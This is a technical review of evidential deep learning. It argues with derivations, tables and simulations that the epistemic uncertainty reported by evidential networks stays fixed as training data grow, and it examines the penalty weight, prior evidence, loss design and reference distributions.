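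The 2022 paper's conclusion that none of these losses is appropriate is therefore correct, even though one of its three supporting arguments is wrong. Jürgens and colleagues, including Bengs, do not discuss the objection. The error does not affect Theorem 1, which is the theorem they generalise from the 2022 paper.

The simulation in the 2022 paper is harder to reconcile with its conclusions. Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses, used squared error as the data-fit term, and searched for the best mixture of two Dirichlet distributions. They divided the range of heads probabilities into 1,000 bins and reported the entropy over the bins, which is 0 for a point mass and 9.97 for the flat distribution. For a fair coin, the averages over ten runs included the following:

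| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Bengs and colleagues stressed that with large weights the distribution is still far from a point mass after 100,000 tosses. In the last three rows of the table, uncertainty decreases at every step, although they also concluded that it does not decrease with sample size.

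The entropy at λ = 10 and 10,000 tosses is the same as at λ = 0.1 and 100 tosses, which suggests that only the ratio λ/N matters. Most of the reported entropies closely match that of a bell curve with variance λ/(2N). Squared error leads to that curve if the penalty is added to the loss once for the whole dataset. The loss in the theorems instead adds a penalty for every toss, which would give an entropy of about 9.7 at λ = 0.1 for any number of tosses. The simulation therefore seems to have used a different loss from the theorems, one that behaves much like Bayesian counting. However, at λ = 0.00001 the paper reports an entropy of 0 throughout, whereas the formula gives about 1.5 for ten tosses.

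### The reference distribution

Monotonicity and convergence describe how uncertainty should change, but they don't determine how large it should be for a given training set. To specify this, Jürgens and colleagues define a reference second-order distribution. Let D be a random training set of N examples, and let θ_D(x) be the prediction at x of the classifier that minimises the ordinary loss on D. The reference distribution at x is the distribution of θ_D(x) as D varies. To approximate it, one draws many training sets from the same source, trains a classifier on each and collects their predictions at x.

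In 2022, Bengs and colleagues argued that learning at this level cannot be frequentist (based on repeated sampling) because the true class probabilities at an input are constant. The reference distribution avoids this problem because it is built by sampling estimates of those probabilities, and the estimates vary from one training set to the next.

For a coin with heads probability p, the standard deviation of the reference distribution is √(p(1 − p)/N). This is close to the width of the counting posterior except for very short runs, so a width that stays fixed as N grows is open to nearly the same criticism under the frequentist and Bayesian standards.

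### Averaging inside or outside the loss

Jürgens and colleagues divide evidential losses by whether they average over the second-order distribution before or after computing the loss. Outer loss minimisation computes the loss for each probability vector and then averages the losses. The data-fit term described earlier, the average of −ln pₜ under Dir(α), is an outer loss. Inner loss minimisation averages the probabilities before computing the loss, which for a Dirichlet distribution gives −ln(αₜ/S). Six of the 16 methods in their overview use an inner loss, mostly for regression.

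Theorem 3.2 concerns inner losses without a penalty. With a Dirichlet distribution, such a loss amounts to ordinary cross-entropy, which is the same for narrow and wide distributions with the same mean. Training therefore has no unique solution, and the reported uncertainty depends on where the optimiser stops.

Deep evidential regression has the same defect. Its networks output four numbers, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve, but the resulting prediction for the target has only three parameters. A network can therefore change two of its outputs together without changing any prediction. For example, it can lower the number of pseudo-observations behind the mean from 100 to 0.1 and adjust another output to compensate. With suitable values for the other two outputs, the reported epistemic variance then rises from 0.02 to 1.8 while the predictive distribution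 stays the same. An inner loss has the same value for both variances, however much data the network is trained on.

For count data, where the second-order distribution is a gamma distribution, the solution is unique. But minimizing the inner loss gives this distribution the width that best fits the scatter of the counts. That scatter is a property of the outcomes, so a larger sample would make the estimate of it more accurate but would not make it smaller.

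Theorem 3.3 covers outer losses without a penalty. It extends Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper from coin tosses to networks, and from Dirichlet distributions to those used for regression and counts. If the network is flexible enough and the loss is convex, predicting a point mass at every training input is one way to minimise the loss. A network that does this reports no epistemic uncertainty, even after training on a small sample.

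In Theorem 3.4, Jürgens and colleagues add the penalty, with weight λ, and show that minimising the resulting loss is equivalent to minimising the data-fit term while keeping the total penalty over all training inputs below some limit t, which depends on λ. They describe this constraint as an "uncertainty budget" that the network cannot exceed, which is a little misleading. The penalty measures how far each distribution departs from the flat one, so the constraint limits total certainty and thus sets a minimum for total uncertainty. An outer loss always favours more certainty, so training raises total certainty to the limit, and λ therefore determines the total.

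Theorem 3.4 is a weak formal result. It states only that the network's distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. Since λ can be 0, a point mass is enough to satisfy it for outer losses. Shen and colleagues derive both this theorem and Theorem 3.3 from their own formula, which gives the optimum for every positive λ.

When trained on tosses of a fair coin, the same kind of network can be too certain without a penalty in its loss, but adding a penalty can keep it from ever becoming certain. The table gives the standard deviation of the heads probability when exactly half of the tosses land heads. The reference column gives the variation between training samples, and the last three columns give the values at the exact minimiser of each loss.

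| Tosses N | Reference distribution | Bayesian counting | Outer loss, no penalty | Outer loss, λ = 0.01 | Inner loss, any positive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.289 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.289 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.289 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.289 |

Without a penalty, an outer loss only favors narrower distributions. If each example adds a penalty, the total penalty grows with the number of tosses, so more tosses never outweigh it. In the inner loss, the data-fit term does not depend on the distribution's width, so the penalty alone determines the width. For a fair coin, the result is the flat distribution, and the network would still report complete epistemic uncertainty about the coin after 10,000 tosses.

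At λ = 0.01, the outer loss gives about the right width for 100 tosses. For a single coin, anyone who knew the sample size could always choose a λ that makes the width correct. In a real problem, however, predictions vary more between training sets at some inputs, such as those near the edge of the data, and a single λ gives every input the same total concentration.

### A simulation with known probabilities

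To compare trained networks with the reference, one has to be able to draw new training sets at will, so Jürgens and colleagues used artificial data. Each input x was a number between 0 and 0.5, and its label was 1 with probability

θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx

This probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. The curve is simple, but the labels are so noisy that estimating it well takes a lot of data.

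The experiment used small networks with two hidden layers, trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples for 5,000 passes through the data. The reference came from drawing 100 training sets of each size and training an ordinary classifier on each. The evidential networks had the same architecture plus a second output. They were trained with an inner or outer loss, either without a penalty or with a penalty weight of 0.01.

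Without a penalty, the outer loss gave very narrow bands around the mean prediction, close to the point masses of Theorem 3.3. With the penalty, the bands widened but still differed substantially from the reference at all three sample sizes. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, the total concentration at this penalty weight should be 102 at every training input. Where the true probability is 0.5, the network should give a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.60, whether trained on 100 examples or 1,000. The inner loss gave wider bands in the run that the paper plots, but other runs on the same data looked very different.

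Jürgens and colleagues then measured the gap between the network's distribution and the reference using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They computed it at 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, for penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Half of that input range has no training data. They described the distance as relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and found that changing the weight by orders of magnitude made little difference.

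This distance is an imprecise measure of width because it also counts differences in the centre. The reference is centred on the average prediction over many training sets, while a network trained on a single set has to centre its distribution on its own estimate. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin 100 times and reports a distribution with exactly the right width around the observed frequency. Its Wasserstein distance from the reference would still be about 0.040 on average. A gambler who claimed to be certain that the coin's true probability equals the observed frequency would score about 0.056, which isn't much worse. This may be one reason the penalty weight seemed to matter so little. No distance is reported for a Bayesian method or an ensemble trained on one sample, so it is unclear how low a good method could score.

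The last part of the simulation tested whether training settles on a solution. Jürgens and colleagues trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes, changing only the random starting weights. With an outer loss and no penalty, the average Beta parameters (the two-class version of the Dirichlet parameters) were still growing at the end, as expected if the optimum lies at infinity. With the penalty, they grew far more slowly. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from one start to the next, and the penalty reduced this variation. These results are stronger evidence for Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 than the Wasserstein distances are, because they don't depend on accepting the reference distribution as a standard.

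A second set of experiments repeated the comparison for regression, with targets equal to x³ plus noise. The networks' average predictions matched the reference closely, but their epistemic uncertainty did not. For the outer loss, adding the penalty did not help.

### Limits of the reference as a standard

The reference distribution depends on the type of model, the loss and the optimisation algorithm, so two engineers with the same data but different architectures would have different references. Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty, but recommend it as the distribution one might expect when the ordinary and evidential networks share these choices as far as possible. The definition also leaves out randomness in training itself, such as the starting weights.

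The reference distribution can also be narrow when the predictions are wrong. Suppose we fit the curve in the simulation with a logistic model whose log-odds are linear in x. The true curve is symmetric over the training range, so with enough data the best fit is a constant of about 0.75. At x = 0, where the true probability is 0.5, every large training set would lead to nearly the same prediction of 0.75, so the reference distribution would show almost no uncertainty. This error would violate Bengs and colleagues' convergence requirement, which calls for a point mass at the true probability, but the reference distribution only measures whether predictions from different samples agree.

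Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, two of whom worked on the reference distribution, have since made a similar criticism of the field. According to *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026), they split epistemic uncertainty into variance, which is the disagreement between models trained on different samples, and bias, which is the distance between those models' central prediction and the truth. They argue that current estimation methods are incomplete because they miss the bias. Nobody can measure this bias directly on real data, because the true probabilities are unknown.

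These objections do not justify the fixed width of evidential networks. In the coin example the bias is negligible, and the width should shrink with more tosses under the reference, Bayesian counting and the 2022 requirements alike. The objections matter more for claims about how large the uncertainty should be in a deep network, where the value given by the reference may not be correct.

### Tests of epistemic calibration

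Hoarau proposes a more practical test that extends ordinary calibration and needs only held-out labels, not fresh training sets. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it assigns a 70% chance are positive. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if this also holds within every group of inputs that share the same second-order distribution. Suppose a model gives an average of 70% to two equally large groups of inputs, with a narrow distribution for one and a wide distribution for the other. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are positive, the model passes the ordinary test but fails the epistemic one.

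Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. If one draws a prediction p from the reported distribution, its average squared distance from the observed frequency f must equal the reported variance. Hoarau interprets this as a check on whether the reported uncertainty reflects the real dispersion of predictions around the truth. The algebra in the proof, however, is

average of (f − p)² = (f − average prediction)² + reported variance

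The reported variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so the condition requires only that the average prediction equal the observed frequency within each group. For inputs whose labels are fair coin flips, Dir(6, 6) and Dir(501, 501) both satisfy it.

An evidential network could therefore do well on this test even though the width of its predicted distribution never responds to the amount of data. In a two-class problem with λ = 0.01, the optimal network gives the correct class an average probability of 101/102 when the input's label is certain, so the test would register a squared error of about 0.0001. Epistemic calibration is useful for checking whether a model's average predictions are accurate at different levels of reported uncertainty, but it cannot show whether that uncertainty is too large or too small.

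Hoarau also derives an "impossibility theorem" that in an epistemically calibrated model, the width provides no further information about the label once the average prediction is known. A user therefore can't tell from the width that the average is biased. Jiménez and colleagues similarly argue that disagreement between models doesn't reflect the bias.

Hoarau measures epistemic calibration error by grouping test inputs according to the joint predictions of all the sampled classifiers, then averaging the gap between squared error and reported variance over the groups. The experiments cover ensembles, random forests, Bayesian methods and two techniques that randomly switch off parts of a network, but no evidential network. On artificial data, a random forest's calibration error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. On CIFAR-10, random forests had a calibration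 error of about 0.04, compared with about 0.01 or less for deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on the artificial data, which suits a straight decision boundary like the model's, but on CIFAR-10 its calibration error reached 0.24 for one class.

The CIFAR-10 task was fairly easy. Hoarau compressed the images with a separate network, then split the ten-class problem into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a cat. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, and most of the reported accuracies are within a few points of that.

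## Whether the penalty and the prior evidence are the cause

A fixed width is a fault in the coin examples by every standard considered so far, but the examples do not show which part of the method causes it. The most hopeful diagnosis is that two settings are wrong and engineers could correct them while keeping everything else. In the target that Shen and colleagues derived, Dir(α₀ + νη), only η comes from the data. The engineer chooses the prior evidence α₀ and sets ν through the penalty weight λ = 1/ν.

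There is good reason to suspect the penalty and the prior evidence. When a posterior fails to narrow as data comes in, a statistician would first ask whether the prior is too strong. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that the prior loses influence as the sample grows in ordinary Bayesian learning, but not in an evidential loss, because "there is one prior per training instance". Experiments also support the suspicion, since researchers who changed the prior evidence got networks that were more accurate and better at spotting unfamiliar images.

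### Lowering the penalty weight

For ten classes and the usual prior evidence of 1 per class, the target published by Shen and colleagues has a total concentration of 10 + 1/λ. The vacuities below are calculated from this target.

| Penalty weight λ | Pseudo-observations ν | Total concentration S | Vacuity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.0099 |
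| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.0010 |

An ideally trained network's vacuity starts at the floor in the last column, and more data does not lower it. If vacuity were calculated by counting labels, it would fall from 0.5 after 10 labels to 0.0010 after 10,000, moving down the table as labels were added. In the network, λ determines the row, and every familiar input stays in that row however much data is added.

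Setting λ to zero removes the floor, but all the uncertainty goes with it.

In the later formula, the true probabilities determine only how the pseudo-observations divide between the classes, not the total concentration. At λ = 0.25, the target is Dir(3, 3) for a fair coin and Dir(5, 1) for one that always lands heads, and the parameters add up to 6 in both cases. Bengs and colleagues had expected the true probabilities to also affect how far a network concentrates its distribution. They reasoned that a network gains little by being certain about a fair coin, since almost any prediction does about equally well.

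The table does not apply to the original 2018 loss as Gao and colleagues describe it. Shen and colleagues analyse that loss with the ordinary penalty, which acts on all the Dirichlet parameters. In Gao and colleagues' account, the penalty first resets the true class's parameter to 1, so it discourages evidence only for the wrong classes. Its weight rises during the first ten passes through the data and then stays at 1. With the logarithmic data-fit term, the ordinary penalty at a weight of 1 would limit the correct class to a probability of 2/11, but the modified penalty imposes no such limit.

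One can work out the minimum of this loss directly, though Gao and colleagues don't. If an input always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so the ideal vacuity is zero at any sample size. If two labels are equally likely, the minimum is at about Dir(1.12, 1.12), which has a vacuity of 0.89. The floor therefore varies with how mixed the labels are but not with sample size.

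### Letting the weight fall as the data grow

If no constant weight works, perhaps the weight should change. Bengs and colleagues observed in their discussion that the penalty ought to be stronger at first and weaker later, which engineers could arrange by making λ a decreasing function of the sample size N. But they objected that this would again put the uncertainty under external control.

This objection seems too strong for a single coin. Bengs and colleagues did not name a rate, but Bayes' rule implies λ = 1/N, so the choice is not arbitrary. At this rate, the penalties on the N examples add up to one whole penalty, and the minimum is Dir(1 + Nη̂), where η̂ is the vector of observed frequencies. This is the counting posterior, which meets both of their requirements.

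The same schedule fails when there is more than one type of input, again by calculation from Theorem 5.1. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, ten classes and 20 types of input, and a lookup table stores separate Dirichlet parameters for each type. One type occurs 5 times and another 5,000 times. At λ = 1/N, both have a total concentration of 10,010. Each of the 20 types gets 10,000 pseudo-observations, which makes 200,000 in total from 10,000 labels.

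An engineer who knew there were 20 types could correct the total by setting λ to 20/N, or 0.002. Every type would then get 500 pseudo-observations, the average number of labels per type.

| Times the input type occurs | Vacuity at λ = 1/N | Vacuity at λ = 20/N | Vacuity from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |

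The correction fixes the middle row, but the rare type still has about a thirtieth of the vacuity it should have, even though users most need a warning on rare inputs.

The schedule also lowers vacuity when the added data are irrelevant, because N counts every example. Suppose the engineer adds 90,000 photographs of cats and dogs to a collection that has 5 photographs of a rare bird. At λ = 1/N, vacuity for the bird falls from 0.0010 to 0.0001, although the new photographs provide no information about birds.

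The requirement that uncertainty vanish in the limit also doesn't settle how fast λ should fall. A weight of 1/√N sends vacuity to zero too, but with 10,000 examples it gives every input 100 pseudo-observations, while 1/N gives 10,000. Outside the single-coin case, then, Bengs and colleagues are right to object that the engineer's schedule for λ determines the reported uncertainty and the labels at the input do not affect it.

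### Charging the penalty once per input

The coin case suggests a better repair. Setting λ = 1/N worked there because the penalties added up to a single penalty for the only input. In a lookup table, one can do the same for each input separately by summing the data-fit terms of all its labels and including the penalty only once.

Let nₖ be the number of labels of class k at an input, and let q be the density of the Dirichlet distribution stored for it. The total loss at that input is

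Σₖ nₖ × (average of −ln pₖ under q) + KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The ordinary evidential loss, divided by λ, has the same form with νηₖ in place of nₖ. Its minimum is Dir(1 + νη), so the minimum here is Dir(1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_C), the counting posterior. The input that occurs 5 times gets a total concentration of 15, and the one that occurs 5,000 times gets 5,010.

Bengs and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bissiri and colleagues that a Bayesian posterior minimises the sum of a data-fit term and a single KL penalty. They contrast the penalty in evidential losses, which applies to every training example, with a prior over whole models, which would add only one term to the total loss. Applying the single penalty to each input of a lookup table extends their argument and does not appear in their paper.

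This partly supports the view that the penalty is the cause, but how many times the loss includes the penalty matters more than how strong it is.

But including the penalty once for an input with n labels is the same as giving each of its examples a penalty weight of 1/n. The engineer therefore needs a different λ for every input, and to set it has to know n, which the evidential network was supposed to estimate.

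A further difficulty arises if the model treats similar inputs alike. Suppose it must give the same output for four inputs with ten labels each. The loss then contains forty data-fit terms and four penalties, so its minimum has ten pseudo-observations, although forty labels inform the shared output. Getting forty would require including the penalty only once for the whole group, which means deciding in advance which inputs belong together.

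### Inputs that never repeat

Photographs and medical scans almost never repeat exactly, so each usually has at most one label. For such data, a penalty per distinct input is the same as a penalty per example with λ = 1. If the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 are all distinct, each would have an optimal total concentration of 11 and a vacuity of 0.91, and its correct class would have a probability of 2/11, or 0.18. These values would be the same with 500,000 distinct photographs. A penalty per distinct input works perfectly in a lookup table, but here it makes the width fixed again, at a much less useful level.

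The usual solution is to assume that labels at nearby points are also informative. Bengs and colleagues give decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods as examples. Both treat the class probabilities as constant within a region, so the labels there can be counted like repeated tosses of one coin.

The count then depends on the size of the region. If a tree divides 50,000 photographs evenly among 100 regions, each has 500 labels, and counting gives a vacuity of 0.020. With 5,000 regions, each has 10 labels and the vacuity is 0.5. Neither value is wrong given its assumption about which photographs are alike. The choice of regions also affects whether uncertainty shrinks with more data. With fixed regions, ten times the data gives ten times the count, so vacuity falls. A nearest-neighbour method that always uses the closest 10 photographs has a count of 10 however large the collection becomes,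 so its vacuity stays at 0.5 unless the engineer increases the number of neighbours as the collection grows.

Charpentier and colleagues' posterior network replaces regions with a density, so its count does not depend on exact repeats. But density is measured per unit of volume, and the unit is arbitrary. Shen and colleagues compressed each CIFAR-10 image to six numbers. Doubling all six numbers for every image would spread the images over 64 times the volume and reduce every density by the same factor. An image with 640 pseudo-observations would then have 10, and its vacuity would rise from 0.015 to 0.5, though the photographs and their labels had not changed. For CIFAR-100, where they used twelve numbers, the factor would be 4,096.

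Training sets the scale, and the loss pushes it towards giving each training input 1/λ pseudo-observations, so λ again determines the overall level. The density can still make the count higher in regions where training inputs are dense than where they are sparse, if the network is not flexible enough to even out the difference.

### The prior weight

The second suspect is the prior evidence. Its usual value comes from subjective logic, where an opinion about an input's class has three parts. Each class has a belief mass. An uncertainty mass u stands for belief that the analyst can't assign to any particular class, and the belief masses and u add up to one. A base rate gives the probabilities that the analyst would use without any evidence. To translate an opinion into a Dirichlet distribution, one also needs a positive number W, the prior weight. With equal base rates and evidence eₖ for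 each of C classes, the translation that Gao and colleagues give is

αₖ = eₖ + W/C and u = W/S, where S = W + total evidence

Sensoy and colleagues set W to the number of classes, which gives the 1 in αₖ = eₖ + 1 and makes u equal to C/S. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) point out in *R-EDL* that subjective logic doesn't require this choice. In their example with 100 classes, a network has 100 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others, but the first class gets a probability of only 101/200, or about one half. With W = 1, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.99. They recommend treating W as an adjustable setting.

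This is a fair criticism of the predicted probabilities. Its bearing on epistemic uncertainty is another matter. Theorem 5.1 allows any prior, and Shen and colleagues list Belief Matching, one of the methods it covers, as having adjustable prior evidence. If the penalty pulls towards a prior of total weight W, the target has a total concentration of W + ν, so

vacuity = W/(W + ν)

If we count labels directly, the corresponding formula is W/(W + n), and a poor choice of W matters little once n is large. In the trained network ν is constant, so W keeps the same share of the total however much data there is.

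Since ν = 1/λ, vacuity equals Wλ/(1 + Wλ). This depends only on the product of W and λ, so the engineer can get the same effect on vacuity by adjusting either one. Neither paper gives this identity, but it follows directly from the target.

| Prior weight W | Vacuity at λ = 0.1 | Vacuity at λ = 0.01 | Vacuity at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
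| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

Dividing W by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. This equivalence also holds in the 100-class example, where the theorem predicts the 100 units of evidence at λ = 0.01. Lowering λ to 0.0001 while keeping W at 100 would also raise the first class's probability to 0.99.

Lowering the prior evidence below 1 per class in the network alone, without changing the penalty, has no effect on the optimum. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to each class's evidence instead of 1, but the penalty still pulls towards the flat distribution. The target is the same as before, and the network can reach it by producing an extra 0.9 units of evidence for every class.

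R-EDL also departs from this analysis in how it measures uncertainty. Chen and colleagues change W but still use C/S, instead of W/S as in subjective logic. The two measures rank inputs identically for a fixed W, but C/S no longer makes sense as a share of belief because it can exceed 1. With prior evidence of 0.1 per class, a network with no evidence has a C/S of 10.

R-EDL also changes the loss. It drops the part of the 2018 loss that penalizes variance, keeping the squared error of the average prediction and a KL penalty. Theorem 5.1 therefore does not apply, but one can again find the minimum directly. If the KL penalty has the usual form, which leaves out the true class's evidence, the optimal evidence is unlimited for an input that always has the same label, and the optimal distribution for a fair coin is Dir(1, 1). Both results are the same for 10 labels and for 10,000, whatever the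 value of W.

In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, the same researchers (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) later rejected the penalty too, arguing that it destroys information in the amount of evidence as well as suppressing evidence for the wrong classes. Their revised method, Re-EDL, keeps the adjustable prior weight and drops the penalty. The fair coin example partly supports their argument, because the penalty there removes all the evidence. Without the penalty, however, the loss depends only on the average prediction, so the data no longer determine the total concentration.

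### What the R-EDL experiments tested

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each method. They measured accuracy and how well the uncertainty separated familiar images from images in other datasets. They scored this separation by the area under the precision–recall curve, with familiar images as the positive class. Like AUROC, this score depends only on how the uncertainty ranks the images.

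One comparison changed the prior evidence and the variance term separately. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with detection scores based on the total concentration. The unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN or objects from CIFAR-100.

| Prior evidence per class | Variance term | Accuracy | Detection of SVHN | Detection of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | 83.55 | 79.12 | 84.18 |
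| 1 | dropped | 88.53 | 83.24 | 86.95 |
| 0.1 | kept | 90.03 | 84.04 | 87.59 |
| 0.1 | dropped | 90.09 | 85.00 | 87.73 |

Lowering the prior evidence on its own raised accuracy by more than six points and SVHN detection by almost five. With the variance term removed, the same change added only about 1.6 points of accuracy and 1.8 points of SVHN detection. The SVHN scores have standard deviations of 3.7 points in the first row and between 1.2 and 1.7 in the last three, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The settings clearly affect performance, but part of the gain in detection may come from having a better classifier.

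The results also depended on W in a way that suggests ordinary tuning. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 83.1% with prior evidence of 0.01 per class, about 90% between 0.06 and 0.5, and 86.4% at 1.5. They chose 0.1 because it gave the highest validation accuracy among the values they considered. That is a sensible way to tune a classifier, but it doesn't test whether the resulting uncertainty is the right size. They acknowledge that what determines the best prior weight needs further study.

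Only one set of experiments varied the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 1, 5 or 20 everyday photographs per class from mini-ImageNet and used bird photographs as the unfamiliar images. Across 10,000 trials with five classes, R-EDL's accuracy rose from 63.9% with one image per class to 81.9% with five and 88.7% with twenty. Its score for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 74.8% to 84.2% and then 85.6%.

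These detection scores don't show whether epistemic uncertainty fell, because they could have been identical if average vacuity had stayed the same while its ranking of the images improved. The main results don't report average vacuity for the three training sizes. If each training image of a class counts as one label for a new image of that class, and the prior weight is 5, vacuity should fall from 0.83 with one image to 0.5 with five and 0.2 with twenty. Comparing the networks' average vacuity with these values would directly test whether an adjustable prior weight makes the uncertainty respond to data.

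## Whether the loss or the output distribution is the cause

Tuning the penalty weight and the prior evidence does not change the core of the method, in which a loss on individual labels trains a network to output one Dirichlet distribution. Several groups have tried to improve this core by changing the loss, the formula for the evidence or the family of distributions. There is good reason to think such a change could work, because neither using a single network nor outputting a Dirichlet prevents the method from representing epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The counting posterior for an input with n labels, Dir(1 + nη), is specified by C numbers, which a single network could output if training led it to them.

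The difficulty is that n drops out of most losses. Suppose a loss adds up one term per training example, and each term ℓ(α, y) depends only on the network's output for that example and on its label. If an input has n labels and a share η̂ₖ of them belong to class k, its average loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(α, yᵢ) = Σₖ η̂ₖ ℓ(α, k)

The right-hand side contains the label shares but not n, so ten labels and ten thousand labels with the same shares lead to the same minimum, for any function ℓ and any kind of distribution described by α. Unlike Theorem 5.1, this argument doesn't locate the minimum, but it covers many more losses. To avoid this result, a method has to include the sample size in its formulas, restrict the outputs a network can give, or stop training before the minimum.

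### The 2018 loss as published

The loss that Sensoy and colleagues published matches Gao and colleagues' account, in which the penalty covers only evidence for the wrong classes, and not the version that Shen and colleagues analyse. For each example it is

Σₖ [(yₖ − αₖ/S)² + (αₖ/S)(1 − αₖ/S)/(S + 1)] + λ × KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and α̃ is α with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for examples the network cannot classify correctly. They also tried two logarithmic data-fit terms, but chose squared error because the logarithmic terms produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results.

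For a coin that always lands heads, a network with no evidence for tails has a loss of 4/(S(S + 1)). This loss keeps falling as S grows, so the ideal vacuity is zero. With the penalty as Shen and colleagues write it, at the same weight of 1, the network would instead settle at about Dir(1.75, 1), with a vacuity of 0.73.

Under the published loss, vacuity for this coin depends on how long training lasts. If a lookup table starts with almost no evidence and is trained by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, its vacuity is about 0.28 after 1,000 updates, 0.16 after 10,000 and 0.09 after 100,000. These values are the same whether the coin was tossed ten times or 10,000 times, provided every toss was heads and each update uses the average loss.

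Engineers usually train in small batches and make a fixed number of passes through the training set, so ten times the data means ten times the updates. Vacuity would therefore fall as the training set grew, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the fall to the extra data, when training longer on the smaller set would have lowered vacuity just as much.

Label noise changes the result because evidence for either class will sometimes be for the wrong label. The table gives the minimum of the published loss at its final penalty weight of 1, with evidence constrained to be non-negative.

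| Share of labels in the first class | Distribution at the minimum | Average probability of the first class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Dir(1.12, 1.12) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 70% | Dir(1.86, 1) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 90% | Dir(5.35, 1) | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 99% | Dir(24.6, 1) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 100% | none | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Vacuity now varies widely between inputs, but it tracks how mixed the labels are, which is aleatoric uncertainty. More data can raise vacuity. For a fair coin, the ideal vacuity is zero after one toss, when all the labels agree, and about 0.89 after a thousand tosses.

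Sensoy and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that learns to treat a large circular shape as evidence for the digit 0. If some sixes in the training data have the same shape, training should reduce that evidence. This is sensible, but by the calculation above the reduction depends on the share of sixes, so one six among 100 such images has the same effect as 100 among 10,000.

The 2018 experiments did not vary the size of the training set, and most did not test the width of the distribution. To compare their network fairly with other methods, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which an ordinary classifier also provides. The network's predictions had high entropy on letters after training on digits, and on CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. In one test they used vacuity instead, and accuracy rose as they lowered the threshold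 above which they discarded predictions. These results are useful for a classifier, but they do not show that the evidence behaves like a count.

### Posterior networks and the sample count

Charpentier and colleagues' posterior network has the strongest theoretical basis among single-network designs for epistemic uncertainty that falls with more data, because it multiplies each class's density by the number of training examples in that class. But the loss also trains the compression, and it favours evidence of ν at each training input regardless of the size of the training set. When the training set grows, the network can offset the larger count by spreading out the compressed inputs, which lowers their density.

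A small change to the network can cancel a tenfold increase in data. The features need to fill ten times the volume, which takes a stretch of only 47% along each axis in the six dimensions that Shen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and 21% in the twelve they used for CIFAR-100. Multiplying the weights of the last compression layer by a constant would stretch the features this way. It need not reduce accuracy, because the classes stay equally well separated relative to their spread.

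This would explain why Shen and colleagues found flat curves for the posterior network and the natural posterior network, although both have the sample size in their formulas. The explanation is an inference from Theorem 5.1. One could test it by recording how far the compressed images spread at each training size, or by freezing the compression and adding data. With the compression frozen, evidence should rise roughly in proportion to the number of examples, although its overall level would still depend on the arbitrary scale of the compressed inputs.

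Density-based outputs were also supposed to help detect unfamiliar inputs, which should land where the density is low. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two compressed features so they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, but the compression had placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. When mutual information was used to distinguish CIFAR-10, the familiar dataset, from SVHN, the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 94.4% for the posterior network and 97.5% for Belief Matching, which has no density model. For the natural posterior network it was 17.8%, far below chance.

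### Other data-fit terms

The Fisher-information loss of Deng and colleagues gives more weight to errors on classes for which the network has little evidence, whereas ordinary squared error weights all classes equally. In Shen and colleagues' formulation, the loss comes from assuming that labels scatter around the class probabilities with a covariance proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix of Dir(α). For a Dirichlet distribution, this amounts to multiplying the squared error for class k by ψ′(αₖ), the derivative of the digamma function. The weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.01 for a class with evidence of 100.

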